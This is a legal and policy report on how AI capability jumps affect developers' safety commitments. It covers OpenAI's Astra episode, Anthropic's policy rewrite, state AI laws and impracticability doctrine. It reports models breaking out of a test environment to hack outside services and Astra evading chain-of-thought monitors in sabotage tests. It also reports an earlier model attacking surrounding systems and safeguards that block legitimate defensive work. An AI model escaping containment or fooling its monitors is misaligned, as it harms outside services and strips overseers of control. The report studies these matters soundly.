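# Who bears the risk when an AI capability jump overturns a safety commitment

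## Safety commitments and the assumptions they rest on

A safety commitment is an undertaking to test, protect, restrict or withhold an AI system. Developers make such commitments in published policies and in contracts with customers, legislatures impose them by statute, and states can exchange them by treaty. Each one rests on assumptions about what AI models can do, how fast they are improving and which precautions work. A capability jump, meaning a gain in what models can do that is larger or earlier than the parties assumed, can make those assumptions wrong while the wording of the commitment stays the same. Keeping the commitment may then cost far more than anyone budgeted for, or require breaking another promise. Contract law and treaty law have old rules about who bears such a cost and when the party who made the promise is released from it. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind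 ChatGPT, faced this problem with a model it called Astra.

### The Astra episode

OpenAI's published safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The April 2025 version sets them for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards against severe harm before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would suffice at that level,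 and it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and continued the work that did. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

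An accident had already slowed OpenAI down. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

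The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Release to a limited set of organisations began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the capability jump. In August OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. In September it attributed the two-week pause to the incident, and the longer hold on the large runs to higher security standards for the place where they would run.

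It is also arguable whether OpenAI kept its commitment, because the wording supports either view. "Halt further development" sounds like a promise to stop all development, which OpenAI never did. But the halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and it spent those weeks writing new standards and allowing work that met them to resume. On a stricter reading, OpenAI broke the commitment by restarting its largest run four days before announcing that the threshold had been crossed, under standards that it alone had judged sufficient.

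OpenAI bore much of this burden itself, reporting great cost and delay to its research. It also reported that its new monitoring system adds overhead of roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, so a job that takes 100 units of computing takes about 120 with the monitor on. Inference is the running of a model to produce output, which also happens during reinforcement learning. The 20% figure is an average over uneven workloads and does not measure OpenAI's total computing bill.

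The safeguards also burdened customers. When the monitor flags a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A flagged task stops if it came through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes happen to legitimate work, including work with no evident link to cybersecurity. At launch, Astra also refused advanced security tasks, such as writing a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company admitted the limits would block some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses. In July, Hugging Face had suffered the consequences of weak safeguards, although it had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests.

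### What a commitment takes for granted

The Preparedness Framework explicitly states an assumption about the pace of progress. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of hacking puzzle, rose from 27% for OpenAI's August 2025 model to 76% for its November 2025 model. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra therefore upset the assumption about pace, though in a narrow sense. OpenAI had foreseen a Critical model,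 defined one and attached a consequence to it, but the model arrived before the rules for handling it.

A commitment can also rest on the assumption that known safeguards are adequate, or that adequate ones will exist when they are needed. OpenAI's framework described safeguards for the High level but specified none for the Critical level. Events in July had already shown that the company's test environments could not contain the models, and its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. By September the company judged that Astra's new safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and it had some evidence for this. In tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with planted temptations to attack surrounding systems instead of solving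 the assigned task, Sol attacked them 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

However, one safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol had, and that it can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers tell it to attempt sabotage. A developer that promises to "maintain" a safeguard can therefore leave a monitor unchanged and still end up with less protection, because the monitored model has improved. The safeguards that OpenAI had in July were not enough for Astra, and OpenAI's own assessment is the main basis for judging whether the new ones are.

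A threshold also depends on tests that can show when a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical safety report published at release, reports that OpenAI retired two automated tests it had used to identify High capability, because models now scored too close to the top for the results to be informative. On a third, ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of published flaws had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On that version, the system card reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol.

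The rating relied heavily on longer trials run by experts. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed 12 more hours to adapt it to the official release. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also found a large gain. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test suite of real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges rated Elite.

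A threshold defined by hardened targets therefore leaves room for competent testers to disagree. The tests did detect that Astra had reached the threshold, so this assumption was weakened but did not fail. However, 25 days passed between the "cannot rule out" finding and the "meets" finding, which is a long time for a contract whose duties begin when the threshold is met.

Astra did not overturn the assumption about competitors. OpenAI had reserved a right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke that right in its August and September announcements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* recounts that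 Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had gone further in February 2026 and withdrawn a commitment to pause training. Anthropic argued that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on. In mid-August, days before OpenAI described a pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that how long such efforts lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

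### Protecting, supplying and paying

A capability jump affects a duty to protect differently from a duty to supply or pay. A duty to protect is an obligation to keep safeguards in place or hold a model back, while a duty to supply or pay is an ordinary commercial obligation, such as providing access to a model or paying for computing power.

If the price of steel doubles after a builder agrees to put up a house at a fixed price, the house costs more to build but is worth no more to the client. With a duty to protect, the cost of protection and the need for it rise together. OpenAI monitors Astra at a 20% overhead because Astra can break into well-defended systems, and the same ability makes Astra dangerous if it is unmonitored. Releasing a developer from its duty because protection has become expensive would remove the protection when the other party most wanted it.

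Even if no known safeguard works at the new capability level, a developer can usually still meet a duty to protect by keeping the model switched off. This may be ruinously expensive, but it requires no scientific breakthrough, so the developer usually cannot argue that the duty is impossible to perform. The fallback disappears once the developer has published the model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

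Safety measures can stop a developer from meeting a duty to supply. A security firm might buy a year's access to OpenAI's best model to write demonstration attacks, then find that Astra, released during that year, refuses the work. The refusal protects the public but deprives the customer of a service it bought, even though the customer may have done nothing wrong. The 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the section on impracticability covers, raises the same conflict. A duty to pay is different, because a developer that rents a data centre for a training run and then pauses the run can still pay the rent, even though it gets nothing in return.

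### Promise, condition, breach and excuse

A commitment such as "stop development if the model reaches Critical" can appear in a company policy, a contract, a statute or a treaty. A company writes its own policy and may try to rewrite it. A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce, and neither party can change the terms alone. A statute, such as California's SB 53, imposes the duty whether or not the developer agrees. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's own safety commitments as legally binding under SB 53 when it reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken them. A treaty binds states to one another. The next section examines how far SB 53 makes a developer's own commitments binding.

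A hypothetical contract can illustrate four terms that recur below. A developer agrees to give a hospital group access to a model for twelve months, and to suspend access within a day if the model receives a Critical rating in testing.

The agreement to provide access is a legally binding promise. The Critical rating is a condition, so the developer has no duty to suspend the model until that rating is given. If the rating is given and the developer leaves the model running, the developer is in breach. The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the hospital group in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise. Trying hard is generally no defence, because most contractual promises are to achieve a result.

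An excuse is a legal rule that releases a party from a binding promise without liability for breach. The parties write conditions into their contract, while courts apply excuses to events the contract does not provide for. If the developer suspends access under the clause, it is keeping the contract and needs no excuse. Without the clause, the same suspension would be a breach unless a court found an excuse.

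Common-law courts start from the position that the promisor bears the risk of changed circumstances. An early statement of that default is the English case *Paradine v Jane* (1647). Paradine sued his tenant, Jane, for unpaid rent. Jane answered that during the Civil War an army under Prince Rupert had driven him off the land, so he had earned nothing from it. The court ordered him to pay. It reasoned that a person who fails to perform a duty imposed by law may be excused if he was prevented through no fault of his own, but a person who takes on a duty by contract must perform it whatever happens, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". The court added that a tenant who keeps any windfalls must also bear the losses.

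Jane could have paid the rent throughout, so the judges did not need such a broad rule to decide the case. Later courts made exceptions to it, which account for most of the doctrines in this report. The default rule still fits the developer with the idle data centre fairly well, because the developer can pay and could have bargained for a right to suspend the rental if safety required a halt.

OpenAI's framework is a policy rather than a contract, but it provides for some risks in advance. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival acts recklessly. It offers no such relief if a model reaches Critical capability before the safeguards are ready, and OpenAI must then halt development until they are. Under these terms, OpenAI bears the risk of an early arrival. A customer whose task is interrupted has to look to its own contract for any remedy.

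## Which commitments are legally binding, and when a company may rewrite its own

OpenAI's framework places the risk of an early Critical model on OpenAI, but that has legal consequences only if somebody can enforce the framework. A company needs a legal excuse for breaking a safety commitment only if the commitment was binding. The first questions are therefore whether it was binding, who could enforce it, and whether the company had kept the power to rewrite it. Only then does it matter whether a capability jump excuses the breach.

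A safety commitment that a company signs in public may not be legally binding. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. It calls on companies to monitor their models' dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* pointed out.

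### Contract and reliance

Common-law courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A developer publishes its safety framework to the public, which gives nothing in return. A paying customer can obtain enforceable safety duties by writing them into its own agreement, as the hypothetical hospital group did when it secured a duty to suspend the model after a Critical rating.

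Someone who relied on a promise without giving anything in return may still have a claim, called promissory estoppel. The usual American statement of the rule is section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 90, a promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably have expected it to make someone act or refrain from acting, if it had that effect, and if only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy, for example to what the person lost by relying on the promise.

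The most likely claimant is an employee. Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job to join a developer that has promised to pause training whenever its safeguards fall behind, and the developer then drops the promise. Some evidence suggests that people make such choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many of the company's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice. The engineer would still have to show a definite promise and reasonable reliance, and a court could more easily award lost salary than order the developer to stop training. Delay can also defeat a claim. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit mission, because he had waited too long to file it (The Sacramento Bee, 2026).

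### Deceptive-practice law

Under consumer-protection law, a regulator has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly, but doesn't have to prove that a contract existed. American regulators have long applied this law to privacy policies, which resemble safety frameworks in that each company writes its own and may later want to change it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote the policy to allow this. The commission alleged that the rentals made the original promise deceptive, and that Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway settled. If courts applied this reasoning to safety frameworks, a developer that relaxed its rules before a model crossed a threshold would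 be in a better legal position than one that did so afterwards.

California is testing whether deceptive-practice law applies to AI safety promises. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state claims OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises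 deceptive. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argued that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. A capability jump might explain why a statement that was honest when OpenAI made it later became untrue, but it would not justify repeating the statement once the company knew it was untrue. Attorney General Bonta's office also contests the premise that the July attack was a surprise. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

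Private groups are using the same law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out four nonprofits' case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to.

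### Statutes that enforce a company's own framework

A statute can require a developer to follow its own framework even if nobody paid for it or relied on it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has done this since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), which is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any of these developers. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and the Act gives customers and the public no right to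 sue over noncompliance.

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what their frameworks require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. Developers may also amend their frameworks, but they must review them every year and report major changes within 30 days (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead*). The Act requires them to publish a justification for any material change, but sets no standard for its quality.

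Suppose a developer finds that a new model has crossed a threshold before the promised safeguards are ready. If it carries on, it violates the Act. But if it rewrites the threshold first, it can carry on and still comply with its amended framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within the month. It would then have little need for an excuse for breaking the old rule, though it could still face a claim that its public statements were misleading.

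Vague wording also lets a developer dispute what its commitments require. The watchdog complaint that Fortune reported was about the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that the framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

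A company can also limit the reach of SB 53 by keeping its voluntary commitments out of the document it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a voluntary policy, and Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A developer's best-known promises may therefore lie outside the document that the law requires it to follow. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

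SB 53's incident-reporting rules, which apply to events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, did not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had once opposed the law, but in August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed two laws on independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). One of them, SB 813, sets up audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, which could eventually give regulators outside evidence about those systems. Both claims in Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI came from older law, although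 a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of other statutes.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, and both laws require developers to follow a published framework and justify material changes to it. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with such a law.

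The European Union gives developers less freedom. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to adopt a framework, follow it, and not release or further develop a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable. It may update the framework, but it must record and explain the changes and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. It must also reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think it is no longer adequate.

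Rewriting the framework does not remove the developer's duties under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently. A developer surprised by a capability jump could argue that it had been careful. That argument is closer to an excuse than anything in SB 53's penalty rules.

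### How a right to amend shifts the risk

If a company reserves the right to amend a promise, the people who relied on the promise, rather than the company, bear the risk that circumstances change. The company may need only a board vote to amend the promise, whereas to be excused from it, the company would have to prove that something extraordinary had happened.

Courts do not enforce an illusory promise, meaning one that leaves performance entirely to the promisor's choice. Where a policy has become part of a contract, a California court may also control how the company ends it. In *Asmus v Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security for as long as no change materially affected its business plan, but later ended the policy without showing that any such change had occurred. The California Supreme Court allowed this by four votes to three. The majority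 held that a company may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and leaves alone any benefits that employees have already earned.

Anthropic's clause requires less notice than that. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic then publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a commitment can end on the day the public learns of the change. The engineer who took a lower salary because of the old version would then have no time to look for another job before the change.

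### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's key commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

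Anthropic had already loosened some smaller commitments. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), in 2024 it finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline and then lengthened the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. A single company might also be unable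 to provide the safeguards required at higher capability levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic reasoned that total risk from all developers is what matters to society, so pausing alone could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Its policy now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic still commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a safety roadmap, whose contents it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company met one of these goals, on finding weaknesses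 in its own safeguards, almost three months early.

Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require Anthropic to delay a model. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or whose use in research has helped double the pace of AI progress.

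If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

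Suppose three developers have highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards. Neither delay commitment applies, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This is the dangerous race that most worried Anthropic, and under the policy it is free to decide what to do.

Anthropic can also redefine the trigger. In version 3.4, it clarified that the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

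Anthropic may do more than its policy promises. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei called the company's latest steps voluntary and hoped to formalise them over time. Until the company does so, outsiders have little basis for demanding that the pause continue.

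### Broken promise or permitted revision?

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the changes, defended them in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself not to change course.

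The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the company with announcing the change in advance, but argues that a company loses trust when it abandons a promise, whether or not the promise was a hard commitment, and that the episode makes future coordination between laboratories and governments harder.

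Karnofsky has the stronger legal argument, at least on contract and promissory estoppel, because a published warning makes it hard to argue that anyone reasonably relied on the commitment being permanent. His acknowledgement about the impression people got still matters, because deceptive-practice law depends on what an ordinary audience would understand, and a reservation deep in a policy may not correct a misleading headline. Mowshowitz's point about trust holds even if no court would hear the case.

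GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, cautiously sides with Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company will not follow. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and it notes that the new risk reports and roadmap still depend largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

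### Would Anthropic's reasons amount to an excuse?

Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its policy, so it did not need a legal excuse for changing it. If the original policy had been a binding contract with no such right, an American court would broadly ask whether a later event had defeated a basic assumption of the contract and made performance impracticable, and whether the company had caused that event or accepted its risk.

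The argument about competitors is weak for now, because courts excuse parties because of events that have happened, and a forecast would rarely be enough. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its earlier warning about rivals also shows that it foresaw the risk when it made the commitment. The argument would be stronger if careless rivals did overtake Anthropic during a pause. The pause might then no longer make the world safer, as it was meant to, which would resemble frustration of purpose.

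The RAND finding looks more like a case of impossibility, but Anthropic could still have kept its promise by not training or deploying the model. The pause commitment existed for cases where safeguards fell short, so accepting a shortfall as an excuse would leave the commitment with no effect.

The other reasons are weaker. Ambiguous tests make it hard to tell whether a duty has begun, but they do not make the duty harder to perform, and Anthropic had already dealt with the ambiguity by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had hoped governments would act faster, but a court would be unlikely to treat that hope as an assumption shared by everyone who relied on the policy. The revision may still have been wise, but a court would probably not have excused Anthropic from its original commitment.

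### How competitor clauses compare

OpenAI's framework sets a duty to protect, with the exception for reckless rivals described earlier. OpenAI must confirm the facts about the rival before using the exception, so its safeguards stay in place while those facts are unclear. Because the exception is part of the framework, using it properly would presumably comply with SB 53.

Anthropic's two delay commitments take effect only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. When it is uncertain, it therefore tends to have no duty to delay, though it may still choose to.

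Google DeepMind had the broadest wording of the three. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. It did not tie that warning to a particular act by a rival, nor did it promise to remain safer than that rival.

The effect of a capability jump depends on which company makes it. If Anthropic suddenly gained a clear lead with a highly capable model, Appendix A would require it to delay until it could make a strong case for safety. In the same position, OpenAI could not use its competitor clause to relax its safeguards, because no rival would have released anything comparable. If a careless rival made the jump instead and released its model, OpenAI could relax its safeguards, but only to a level still above the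 rival's. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, and its policy would not require it to keep its safeguards above the rival's.

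## Impracticability: when performance becomes too hard or illegal

If a capability jump makes a developer's contractual promise much harder to keep, and the contract has no clause for that event, the developer has to ask a court to excuse it from performing. Its best plea is usually impracticability, which covers events that make performance impossible, illegal or extremely burdensome. The doctrine began as an exception to the rule in *Paradine v Jane*, a 1647 case in which a tenant had to pay rent for land that an army had taken from him.

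### From a burnt music hall to the modern rule

In May 1861 Caldwell agreed to let Taylor use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for four days of concerts at £100 a day. The hall burned down before the first concert, through neither side's fault, and Taylor sued for the money he had spent on advertising and preparations. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), Mr Justice Blackburn accepted the old rule of strict liability but confined it to unconditional promises. Both sides had contracted on the basis that the hall would still be there, so he read into the contract a condition that excused them if it was destroyed. Judges already did something similar for personal services, where an author's executors owed no damages if the author died before finishing a book. The court released Caldwell from providing the hall and Taylor from paying for it.

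After the fire, nobody could have provided that hall. American courts later also excused performance that was possible but ruinously expensive. In *Mineral Park v Howard* (1916), a contractor had agreed to dig gravel from a landowner's site, then hit the water table and faced about ten times the expected cost. The California court excused the contractor from digging, reasoning that the situation was no different from a total absence of gravel (quoted in *Revolting Developments*, Wirtz's 2012 critique of the modern doctrine).

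Two texts now set out the American rule. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that almost every state has enacted, covers sellers of goods. Section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which is based on the UCC section, covers contracts generally. Under section 261, a party seeking to be excused from performing must meet five requirements.

The event that makes performance impracticable must occur after the parties make the contract. If the obstacle already existed, a neighbouring section applies, and the party seeking to be excused must also show that it had no reason to know about the obstacle.

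The parties must have made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. Taylor and Caldwell, for example, assumed that the hall would not burn down. Stable market prices and a party's own ability to pay its bills do not usually count as basic assumptions.

The event must have made performance impracticable, which means that performing would involve extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury or loss. A cost increase within the normal range is not enough, because a fixed-price contract exists to cover that risk.

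The party must not have been at fault. A later section deals with developers that bring the event on themselves.

Finally, the defense fails if the contract's wording or the circumstances place the risk on the party claiming it. A company that promises to perform whatever happens owes damages even if performance becomes impossible. Courts sometimes infer such a promise. Union Carbide sold ethanol at a price that rose with its raw material costs, up to a ceiling. When oil producers drove those costs far higher than expected, the judge inferred from the ceiling that Union Carbide had accepted the risk of any increase beyond it. A court could reach the same conclusion about a developer whose contract lets it pass on higher computing costs up to a cap.

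### How much extra cost is too little

Most of the well-known cost figures come from ships that had to sail around Africa because war had closed the Suez Canal. In 1956 Transatlantic Financing agreed to carry wheat from the United States to Iran for $305,842.92. Egypt blocked the canal while the ship was at sea, adding about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. The company delivered the wheat and claimed $43,972 in extra costs, about 14% of the price.

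Judge Wright (1966), in *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States*, applied a three-part test. Something unexpected must have happened, the risk of it must not have been allocated by agreement or custom, and it must have made performance commercially impracticable. The closure of the Suez Canal was unexpected enough, because ships normally used that route. Everyone in shipping knew of the crisis, but he declined to infer from this alone that Transatlantic had accepted the risk, since parties often leave known risks out of their contracts. Still, the company had shown that it was willing to take abnormal risks, so he applied a stricter standard to its claim of impracticability. The longer route did not endanger the wheat, the ship was fit for the voyage, and the owner was at least as able as the government to insure against the closure. He held that an extra expense of 14% did not make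 performance impracticable.

The Suez Canal closed again in June 1967, when an American Trading tanker bound for Bombay was 84 miles from its entrance. The ship turned back and sailed 18,055 miles instead of 9,709. The owner sought $131,978.44 on top of the agreed price of $417,327.36, an increase of almost a third. Judge Mulligan rejected the claim in *American Trading and Production Corporation v. Shell International Marine Ltd* (1972). He noted that the owner had warned the ship of a possible diversion before it crossed the Mediterranean, so the owner could have avoided some of the cost.

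Courts have also refused to excuse larger increases. Mulligan cited an English case in which the House of Lords found no excuse even though the closure had exactly doubled the freight cost. In *Iowa Electric v Atlas* (1978), a federal trial court refused to excuse a seller whose costs had risen 52.2%, even though performing at the agreed price would have cost it about $2.7 million. A higher court later reversed that decision on other grounds.

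No court in this group set a percentage at which the excuse applies. A tenfold increase was enough in *Mineral Park*, but a doubling was not enough in the English case. Wirtz complains that judges have turned the question into a "numbers game" by comparing percentages with those in earlier cases, where the courts never explained why the figures fell short. He also finds that proving a loss does little to help a party's plea, although failing to prove one can hurt it.

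### When the government forbids performance

A government order gives the promisor a better argument than a rise in costs does. Under section 264 of the Restatement, if having to comply with a domestic or foreign order makes performance impracticable, the law treats the order as an event that the parties assumed would not happen, so the promisor does not have to prove that basic assumption. It must still show that it was not at fault and had not accepted the risk.

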